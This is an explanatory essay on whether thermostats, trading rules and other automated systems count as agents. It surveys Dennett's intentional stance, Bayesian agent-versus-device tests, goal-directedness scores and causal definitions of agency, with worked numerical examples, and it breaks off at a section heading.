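# Whether simple automated rules can become agents, and how agents differ from designed mechanisms

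## What do we mean by a rule, a mechanism and an agent?

An agent, in philosophy and in artificial intelligence, is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the clearest example, and no one seriously counts stones as agents. Thermostats, vending machines, share-trading programs and many other automated systems are harder to classify, because they sense something and respond to it without anyone's help. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and lawyers disagree about whether such systems are agents, whether they could become agents, and what would have to change for that to happen. Some of the disagreement is about how these systems behave, but much of it arises because each field uses the same words differently.

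An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes, and at a certain bend it opens or closes an electrical contact that controls the boiler. Suppose the dial stands at 20°C. A typical device then works like this:

- below 19.5°C, switch the boiler on;
- above 20.5°C, switch it off;
- in between, leave the switch as it is (otherwise the boiler would flick on and off every few seconds).

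A decision rule is a fixed mapping from what a system senses to what it does. A thermostat's whole rule is to switch the boiler off when a metal strip bends far enough to open a contact, and on again when the strip bends back. The boiler warms the room until the strip opens the contact, and the room then cools until the strip closes it. Engineers call this loop negative feedback, because the device responds to a change in temperature by counteracting it. The room stays near 20°C, although no part of the device contains a description of a warm room.

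Under the definition that most students of artificial intelligence learn, this is an agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, apply the word to anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that change something outside. The strip is a sensor and the contact is an effector, so the thermostat qualifies. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the same textbook, lists thermostats beside humans and robots and gives the general form of an agent's behaviour as a function

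f : P* → A,

where P* is the set of all possible histories of percepts (what the sensors deliver) and A is the set of actions. A thermostat uses hardly any of that history: the present reading and the present state of the switch settle what it does. Other teaching material agrees. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and their examples include both a stock trader and a thermostat.

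Calling the thermostat an agent in this sense is a weak claim. Russell and Norvig describe the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. An engineer who uses it describes a device by its inputs, its outputs and some measure of success. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for something that has aims, takes the world to be a certain way, and acts as it does because of both. Many of them deny that a thermostat does any of this.

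### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this dispute the framework that most later writers use. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material state and the laws of nature. These are enough to predict how a stone falls. A stone dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall from 20 metres takes about two seconds. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds no new prediction.

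Someone taking the design stance predicts a device's behaviour from its function. A householder who knows what a thermostat is for can predict that the boiler will come on when the room cools, without knowing whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a microchip. The prediction holds as long as the device works. If an electrical contact has corroded, the householder has to use the physical stance to predict what will happen.

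Both of these strategies become impractical with a chess program. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from the program. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent, working out what information it has and what it is trying to achieve, and expecting the move that best serves those goals. "Rational" here means only that the design is close to optimal for the goals in question, so these predictions fail wherever the program plays badly. They are also rarely exact, but they narrow the possibilities a great deal. Dennett (1981) estimated in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the very many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

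Dennett went beyond advice about forecasting. He claimed that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that agency would then depend on the observer, since a cleverer observer could predict the behaviour without the stance. Dennett replied that there is a real pattern in the behaviour, whether or not an observer needs it, and that only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks it out. He imagined Martians who can compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had about the same effect on the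 market.

Dennett granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he thought they had little content. The same control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to other parts, so nothing inside it is about heat in particular. If the thermostat could also find out the temperature in several ways, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping, its inner states would become harder with each addition to reinterpret as being about anything else. Dennett saw "no magic moment" in this progression at which real representation of the world begins, and the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an enormous one.

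Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but still excludes the thermostat. He proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and saying that the creature wants food explains nothing further. Another animal might get food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells. Those occasions are united only by the fact that the animal could do something to get food and did it, so saying that it wants food adds to the explanation. Bennett stresses that the condition depends on how complex the behaviour is, not on whether the thing is alive or manufactured. Complexity comes in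 degrees, but some things behave too simply to meet the condition at all.

Bennett's position seems stronger, at least for very simple rules. Dennett himself refused to count a lectern as a believer. One can "predict" that it will stay put because it wants to, but the intentional stance adds no predictive power in that case. Anyone who has read the three-line rule above could say the same about the thermostat. Dennett resisted this conclusion about the thermostat because it would make a thing's status depend on how much engineering the observer knows. Bennett's condition avoids this problem because it depends on the variety in the behaviour itself. The behaviour test makes a similar comparison by calculating whether a goal or an input-output rule better explains what observers saw a system do.

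### Telling agents from ordinary programs

Computer scientists faced a related problem in the 1990s, when "software agent" became a fashionable label. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten definitions then in use and tested many of them on a payroll program, which nobody wants to call an agent. Under the textbook definition, an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it. If whatever supplies input and receives output counts as an environment, every program meets this definition, including the payroll program.

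Their own definition of an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and by acting affects what it will sense later. The payroll program does not meet this definition because the cheques it prints do not normally change the figures it will read next month, and because it does nothing between runs. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as a person types might qualify.

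Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that the thermostat also meets their definition, and they accept this as an odd result of an extreme case. It qualifies because an agent's "own agenda" can consist of goals that another agent designed into it. A stricter reader would call the thermostat's goal a derived purpose, one it has only because someone made it or uses it for that purpose, and would require something more before calling the agenda its own.

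Franklin and Graesser also distinguish between two everyday meanings of "agent". The first is one who acts, and the second is one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does. Their definition covers the first meaning. Lawyers use the second when they speak of an agent and a principal.

Much of the confusion about simple systems comes from running together four properties that can occur separately.

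Automatic operation means that a system runs without a person deciding each step, as a payroll program or a music box does. Influence on the world means making a difference to things outside the system. A stone that cracks a windscreen does this without sensing anything. Autonomy is the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on its own experience or goals rather than on what its designers fixed. A thermostat has almost none, because the manufacturer chose the rule, the householder chose the temperature, and the thermostat's readings change neither. Agency is acting in pursuit of goals, and the accounts above differ over what that requires. The intentional stance works very well on a chess program with fixed code, even though the program has little autonomy.

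The vocabulary is not settled, so it is easy to confuse one property with another. A report that a program "acted autonomously" may mean only that nobody was operating it at the time. In Franklin and Graesser's classification, "autonomous" means only that a system controls its own actions, so every agent is autonomous by definition, even a thermostat. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) instead treats autonomy as a separate scale, on which agents may be autonomous, dependent or controlled. This usage is safer here because it allows for an agent with very little autonomy.

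### Three senses of "mechanism"

"Mechanism" causes as much trouble as "agent", because engineers, economists and statisticians each have a technical use for it.

- A designed mechanism is an artefact that carries out a purpose its makers or users gave it. Thermostats and vending machines are designed mechanisms, and so is a trading program. This sense matters in the argument over whether a thing built for someone's purpose can have goals of its own, and again when courts ask whose act a program's trade was.
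- A market mechanism is the set of rules of exchange that turn orders into trades and prices, such as an auction. It matters in arguments about whether moving a price takes an agent, whether many simple rules can add up to one, and what happens to prices when trading programs learn.
- A causal mechanism is a relation in a model that fixes how one quantity depends on others. In a model of a heated room, one such relation makes the next temperature equal to the present temperature, plus the warming from the boiler, minus the cooling through the walls. The adaptation test uses this sense. It asks whether a system would change its decision rule if its actions had different effects, and a decision rule is itself one of the relations in the model.

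A trading program can involve mechanisms in all three senses. Someone built it for a purpose, its orders are subject to the rules of an exchange, and an economist may model the whole arrangement as a set of causal relations. The contrast between agents and mechanisms concerns only designed mechanisms, and the two may overlap. A chess program, for example, is plainly an artefact and perhaps also an agent.

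### A rule that trades

The simplest useful example from finance is a program that buys one unit of something, say one share, after its price rises, and sells one after its price falls. Write p(t) for the latest price at step t and a(t) for the program's order, with +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale:

- a(t) = +1 if p(t) > p(t−1);
- a(t) = −1 if p(t) < p(t−1);
- a(t) = 0 if the price has not moved.

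This is a decision rule in the same sense as the thermostat's. In a market, an order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at once at the best price on offer. The exchange keeps the waiting limit orders in a list called the order book, and its market mechanism matches each incoming order with the best waiting one. "The price" in the rule above means the price of the most recent trade.

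Suppose that the last two trades took place at 99 and then 100, and that three people are waiting to sell one share each, at 101, 102 and 104. The price has just risen, so the program sends a market order and buys at 101. That trade is now the latest price, and it is higher than the one before. The program therefore buys again, at 102, and then again, at 104. No news has arrived and no other trader has bought anything. The program has pushed the price up by using up the cheapest offers, and this change in price, caused by a trader's own orders, is called price impact. A common simplification makes it proportional to the order:

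p(t+1) = p(t) + λa(t) + e(t),

where λ (lambda) measures how far one unit moves the price and e(t) stands for everything that other traders do. If e(t) is zero and λ is positive, a single rise is enough to keep the program buying at every later step, for as long as its money and the supply of sellers last. The thermostat's output reverses the change it sensed. The trading rule's output repeats it, an arrangement that engineers call positive feedback.

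λ is large in a thin market, which has few waiting orders, and very small in a deep one, where thousands of shares wait at each price. In a deep market, the program's orders therefore have almost no effect on the prices it reads next. Franklin and Graesser's definition requires that an agent's actions affect its later sensing, so the same few lines of code could meet that requirement in a thin market and fail it in a deep one. They would probably accept this, since they hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. Their example is a robot whose only sense is vision, which stops being an agent in the dark.

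One can also take the intentional stance towards the program and say that it wants profit and believes that rising prices will keep rising. In a deep market, this description predicts the program's orders as well as the rule does. In the thin market, the two predictions differ. A person with that aim and belief who noticed that their own purchases had caused the last three rises would have good reason to stop, because there may be nobody to sell the shares to at 104. The program buys again because its rule uses only the direction of the last price change, not its cause.

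## Can watching behaviour show that a system is an agent?

An outsider who can see the trading program's prices and orders, but not its code, can still ask whether a goal or an input-output rule better explains the record. This comparison is the behaviour test. It works on anything that takes inputs and produces outputs, including animals and programs too large for anyone to read. Researchers have given it an exact mathematical form.

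### Two descriptions of one record

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from two of Dennett's stances, the physical and the intentional, and set the design stance aside. They use "device" for a system described directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and "agent" for a system described by the function it optimises. Every physical system can be described both ways, so they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. The classification does not depend on whether the system had a maker, so a designed mechanism can be classed as an agent.

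The calculation has five steps.

1. The observer records what the system sensed, x, and what it did, y, at each of T steps.
2. The observer lists the input-output rules that might lie behind the record and gives each rule d a weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1. Each rule assigns the record some probability, and the weighted average of these probabilities, M_d = Σ w(d) × d(y|x), is the mixture of devices.
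3. The observer then lists candidate goals. For each goal u, one works out the best action at every step and assumes that a system with this goal takes it with probability 1 − ε and does something else with probability ε. Averaging over all error rates ε gives a probability π_u for the record, and averaging over the goals gives the mixture of goal-seekers, M_g = Σ w(u) × π_u(y|x).
4. Before looking at the record, the observer gives each mixture a probability of 1/2.
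5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d). The two halves from step 4 cancel.

Averaging stops a list of rules from gaining an unfair advantage by being long. With enough rules on the list, one will fit any record perfectly, but that rule holds only a tiny share of the total weight, so its fit adds little to the average.

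Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrast it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose policy network can play well by choosing a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. The network only reacts, as a thermostat does, but a description of its reactions is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Under this test, a purely reactive system can therefore be a clear case of an agent.

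### Trials on a grid

The experimenters tried the method in a gridworld, a map of square cells on which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so nothing inside the triangle was reacting or pursuing anything. The calculation used only the triangle's path.

A device in these trials responds to the kind of cell ahead of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 contexts, and so 4^24 possible rules, more than 10^14. A goal-seeker knows the map and heads for one of the four balloons. The results below are negative log likelihoods (the natural logarithm of the record's probability, with its sign reversed), so a lower number means a better description.

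| Path of the triangle | Device | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of k between the columns means odds of e^k to 1. The straight path favours the goal-seeker by 6.85, or odds of roughly 940 to 1. The roundabout path is a much worse route, but it favours the goal-seeker by more because it is a longer record and a simple reactive rule explains it badly.

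The rows for the wall-following triangle and the random path need some caution. A casual observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues reply that the simple rule "turn right at a wall" removes that impression. But the four candidate goals were all balloons, so the figure of 45.55 does not measure how well the goal of avoiding walls would have done. The random path comes out as a device, at about 12 to 1, even though neither description fits it. Giving each of the four moves a one-in-four chance at every step would score 138.6, better than both. The test has no third category, so it has to classify even random movement as either an agent or a device.

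### The trading rule over twenty steps

The rule in the running example from finance buys one unit after a price rise and sells one after a fall. Suppose an observer watches it for 20 steps in a deep market, 10 after rises and 10 after falls. The price moves every time, so the rule buys or sells at every step.

For the device description, the formula multiplies together one factor for each context c:

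(A − 1)! × T(c,1)! × … × T(c,A)! / (T(c) + A − 1)!

Here A is the number of possible actions, T(c) is how often the context arose, and T(c,i) is how often the system then took action i. The formula follows from treating every set of tendencies within a context as equally likely before any behaviour is observed. The trading rule has two actions and two contexts, "after a rise" and "after a fall". The grid trials also included the last action in the context, but this example leaves it out. Each context gives 1! × 10! × 0! / 11! = 1/11, so the whole record has probability 1/121.

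For the goal description, let profit be the only candidate. Where there are two actions and one of them is always better, the agent formula reduces to

1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)),

where T⁺ is the number of steps at which the system took the better action and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ steps out of T. The "better" order is the one with the higher expected profit, so the answer depends on the market.

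In one market, the better order also depends on information that the program receives but its rule ignores, such as the number of orders waiting on each side. A trader who used that information would have placed the same order as the program at 12 of the 20 steps. The formula gives 1/(21 × C(20,12)) = 1/2,645,370, and the device description fits better by about 21,900 to 1.

In another market, price moves tend to continue, so all 20 orders, which buy after a rise and sell after a fall, maximise expected profit. The formula gives 1/21, and the goal description fits better by about 5.8 to 1, so the probability of agency is 85%.

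The system runs the same code and places the same orders in both markets. In the second market, the goal description does better because it has only one unknown, how often the system errs. The device description has two, what the system does after a rise and what it does after a fall. Part of this advantage comes from the observer already knowing that price moves continue in this market, which the calculation doesn't count.

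The margin is also small. If one of the 20 orders had been the worse one, the goal description would give 1/420, and the device description would be ahead by about 3.5 to 1. If the observer had listed six equally weighted goals and the other five fitted badly, the goal description would give about 1/126, slightly less than the device description.

In a market where price moves tend to reverse, the program places the worse order all 20 times, so T⁺ is zero and the formula again gives 1/21. The program reliably bets the wrong way, yet it still counts as a profit-seeker at 5.8 to 1, because the average over error rates includes systems that err every time. An observer could avoid this by ruling out error rates above one half. The problem is smaller on the grid, where there are several possible wrong moves and the formula divides the probability of an error among them.

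### Accidents and small repertoires

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the test considers only what a system actually does. They imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the test may classify it as an agent.

The formulas above give a tie for the rock. Suppose we describe the rock as either staying put or rolling away at each of T steps, and it always stays. The device formula then gives 1/(T + 1), and so does the agent formula if blocking the pipe is the only goal. The probability that the rock is an agent therefore stays at one half however long anyone watches, which seems too high for a rock but does not misclassify it.

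The trading rule strengthens the objection. There are only four ways to assign an order to a rise and an order to a fall, so someone who chose between them by tossing two coins would have a one-in-four chance of getting the rule that suits a trending market. Every order would then look like the pursuit of profit. Watching for longer would not reveal that the rule was chosen by chance. After 200 steps, half of them after rises, the odds in favour of agency grow from 5.8 to 1 to about 51 to 1, though the observer has learnt nothing new about the program. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether the system would have adapted if its actions had different effects.

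Their other complaint concerns systems with very few possible behaviours, such as a light switch. Orseau's method favours a goal when it is a more compact description than the rule, but a rule for a single yes-or-no choice is already as compact as a description can be. For one decision between two actions, both formulas give a probability of 1/2 whatever the system does, so observing it provides no evidence. This seems less damaging than the problem of accidents, because a probability close to one half is reasonable when there is almost no evidence. It is a problem only for someone who needs a definite verdict on such a simple system.

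### How much depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability and intend it to reflect the observer's background knowledge and biases. They do not claim to detect a fact about the system that holds for everybody. In the trial where the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another, whether it is classed as an agent or a device depends on what the observer assumes about goals. The device description scores 64.49, where lower is better. The goal description scores 30.30 if the observer allows for occasional changes of goal, but 92.14 if the observer assumes a single fixed goal.

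The choice of weights raises a deeper difficulty. To cover every computable rule, an observer can use Solomonoff's prior, which gives a rule of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter rules get more weight. But one of these rules is a program that combines a general-purpose planner with a goal, and the observer has to count it as a device. The agent description's advantage over the device description can therefore never exceed the number of bits needed to write down the planner, however long the record.

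Orseau and colleagues consider penalising rules for running time as well as length, which penalises devices heavily for planning. The agent description's planning isn't penalised, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, so that a goal of length ℓ has a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They offer this weight as an example, and nothing in their trials supports it over another.

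Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper under the name McGregor McGill, has since come to doubt the project. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and that many different interpretations usually fit the same behaviour. They pair the goal with an imagined environment, which stands for what the system believes about the world, and count a system as rational if it maximises the chance of success in that environment. In the mathematical companion, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique best policy for some such pair. (A policy is a complete specification of how a system acts on what it has sensed.)

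One half of the proof shows that a policy that sometimes chooses at random cannot be the only optimal one. If it chooses between two actions at random and is still optimal, both actions must be equally good, so a policy that always took the first would do just as well. The other half shows that for any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment in which success depends on doing exactly what that policy prescribes. The thermostat and the running trading rule are deterministic, so each is uniquely optimal for some invented goal. McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work "calls into question" whether one can tell agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

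Their theorem does not refute the 2018 calculation, because the calculation depends on how much weight each goal gets and not on whether a fitting goal exists. But it does show how heavily the verdict depends on those weights. Suppose that the observer of the circling triangle adds a fifth goal, "keep going round in circles", with the same weight as the other four, and that every move serves it. The goal description then scores about 4.9, against 18.01 for the device description, so the verdict no longer favours the device. To restore that verdict, the observer would have to give the new goal a weight below about one in 2.5 million. Most people would agree that the goal only restates the rule and deserves a penalty, but no one has shown how large the penalty should be.

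*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any test for agency needs a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and any behaviour fits a goal that assigns the same value to everything. We can exclude such cases by preferring simple goals, or by some other principle, but observing behaviour cannot tell us which principle to use. The paper presents this as a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. The argument about goals seems right, but it does not imply that all frames are equally good, and the paper lists the choice between frames as an open problem.

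### Scoring a policy against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the comparison between two descriptions with a score. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a given goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

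To find out what behaviour the goal predicts, one cannot simply assume a perfect mouse, since a clumsy one may want the cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could achieve, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, the resulting policies all have the form

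π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where d is the action, s is what the mouse senses, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of d given s, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

The MEG score is then

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

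where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the mouse actually does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms. The value of β that best predicts this mouse is log 2, at which π_β also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while chance gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

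Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. The score is also zero for any outcome the system cannot influence, so a weather vane scores zero for making the wind blow, even though it follows the wind perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for a grid with a cliff along one edge and a gusty wind, and then enlarged the target area. The goal-directedness score, measured against the true goal, was 37.8 with one target square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. As a target gets easier to hit, more policies hit it, so success is weaker evidence that a policy aims at it.

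### What the score leaves unsolved

MEG works well for systems with few possible actions. A single choice between two actions can score at most 0.69, and a long series of choices among many actions can score much higher, so slight evidence leads to a low score instead of a false conclusion.

Accidental success remains a problem for MEG. In the trending market, the trading rule always places the order with the higher expected profit, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 per step towards profit. In the market where it agrees with the better-informed trader at 60% of steps, it scores about 0.02, assuming equal stakes at each step. The change of market has the same effect as in the 2018 test, and MEG has no rival device description that could count against the high score. The two tests also treat perverse behaviour similarly. MacDermott and colleagues note that the worst possible policy can score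 as high as the best, so the trading rule would also score 0.69 in the reversing market. They suggest giving worse-than-random policies a negative score, which would fix this, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

The experiment with the larger target offers some protection against accidents, since a hard goal is difficult to achieve by luck. This protection is weaker for a rule with few contexts. Twenty correct orders follow from only two settings, what to do after a rise and what to do after a fall, so they don't count as twenty separate successes. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in some circumstances and fail in others, and suggest that changing the circumstances might expose it.

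The score also depends on which utility functions, outcomes and inputs the observer considers. If the utility functions are flexible enough, any deterministic policy has the maximum score towards its own actions, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the outcome that a system aims at. The trading rule scores 0.02 in the mixed market only if the observer assumes that the program could have used the waiting orders. If the program can sense only the last price change, and following that change pays more often than not, the rule is the best available policy and scores 0.69.

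Calculating MEG also takes more than watching, because it requires running other policies in the same environment and measuring the results. That is easy on a grid but hard in a live market, where nobody can rerun a past day with different orders.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG using a series of odd cases. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement is then as good as any other, and they argue that whether the mouse counts as a "black hole collector" depends on how one models the situation. This is not a strong objection, because if only the final outcome matters, all policies achieve the same utility and MEG scores them all zero, which seems correct.

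Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these goals. Results in the MEG paper support this argument. When the target on the cliff grid was four squares long, the optimal policy scored 18.9 towards the true goal. A search over other utility functions found one that scored 35.4, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. The goal that best fit the behaviour was therefore not the one the researchers had used to calculate the policy.

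MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if a trader's orders affect her retirement only through her bank balance, she scores at least as high towards the balance as towards the retirement, so the score cannot show which of the two she ultimately cares about.

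Rajcic and Søgaard add that MEG assumes a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the score describes how well the observer's model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues had already made the same point about the probability they calculate. This conclusion is more troubling for an engineer who hopes to certify that a program has no hidden goals than for a follower of Dennett.

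Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal altogether. They imagine drawing reward functions at random and taking a near-optimal policy for each, and they compare this with drawing policies at random. The score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a reward) / P(π | drawn directly).

A policy scores highly for goal-directedness if many possible goals would lead to it. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small random environments and trained a classifier to tell goal-directed policies from others. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for ever, which goal-directed policies tended not to do. With this approach, the observer doesn't need a list of candidate goals, but still has to make a similar choice about which reward functions are likely.

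### Wanting, being able and being mistaken

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it incompetently. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues try to distinguish these cases. They first estimate how well a language model, a program trained to produce text, can do each part of a task, such as measuring blocks to build a tower. They then compare its performance on the whole task with what those abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and a score of 0 means its performance is random. A model that measures badly will not build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

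A third explanation of failure is that the system is mistaken about its situation, which a record of its actions may not reveal. For this reason, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids of different sizes, and compared each move with the best one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

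However, the model's behaviour changed when the researchers added a key that opened nothing to some grids. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were steps towards the key. An observer who scored its moves only by whether they led towards the goal would record a few errors and miss the pattern in them.

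Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the grid as the model represents it. Biehl and Virgo (2022) had proposed a stricter, theoretical version of this idea in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They allow an observer to attribute beliefs to a system only if its internal states change as Bayes' rule requires when new information arrives, and to attribute a goal only if its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This rules out more interpretations than behaviour alone can, because the internal states must fit as well.

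It can also be hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from each network's weights, the fixed numbers inside it, which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so there may be no common sign to find. These networks only sorted points into two groups, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied a large model and read its activity while it worked on a task. The failure on the small networks therefore does not show that the same would happen with the large one. But Arghal and colleagues had told their model where to go and knew what to look for. It would be much harder to search an unfamiliar program for a goal that nobody gave it.

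## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A record of a system's behaviour covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed. An experimenter can learn more by changing the circumstances and checking whether the system changes too. Kenton and colleagues build on this idea by defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or decision rule, if its actions had different effects. The adaptation test is based on this definition.

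This question rests on the idea that agents act for reasons. An agent takes an action because it expects a result it wants, so it loses that reason if the action no longer leads to the result. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it, the firm would probably change its price. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

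Adapting in this sense is different from reacting. A thermostat acts differently at 18°C and 22°C, but it follows the same rule at both temperatures. The test is whether the rule itself would change if the system's actions had different effects.

### Causal graphs with a second layer

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. W directly affects V if the probabilities of V's values change when an experimenter sets W to different values and holds everything else fixed. Setting a variable by force is called an intervention. A barometer's needle tends to fall before rain, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain, so the graph has no arrow from the needle to the weather.

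The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), ends up in one of the outer squares (X), and either gets some cheese or doesn't (U). The graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

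If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right when the cheese is there, or slip left when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left finds the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should go right.

This graph cannot show that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese were usually on the left. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second layer. Each variable gets a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones with arrows into it. The mechanism variable for X is the slipperiness of the floor, p. For U it is the distribution of the cheese, q, and for D it is the mouse's decision rule.

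People who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because it fails where there are agents. The mouse's rule depends on how slippery the floor is and on where the cheese tends to be, so the second layer has arrows from both to the rule. These arrows run from what happens after the choice to the rule behind it. This doesn't require backward causation, because the mouse learned about the ice and the cheese on earlier occasions.

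The mouse needs some way to find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the squares again and again. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn from it, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once the learning has settled. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese once, without warning, the mouse will go right and miss it. This is no evidence against the mouse being an agent, because it had no chance to learn about the change.

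### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

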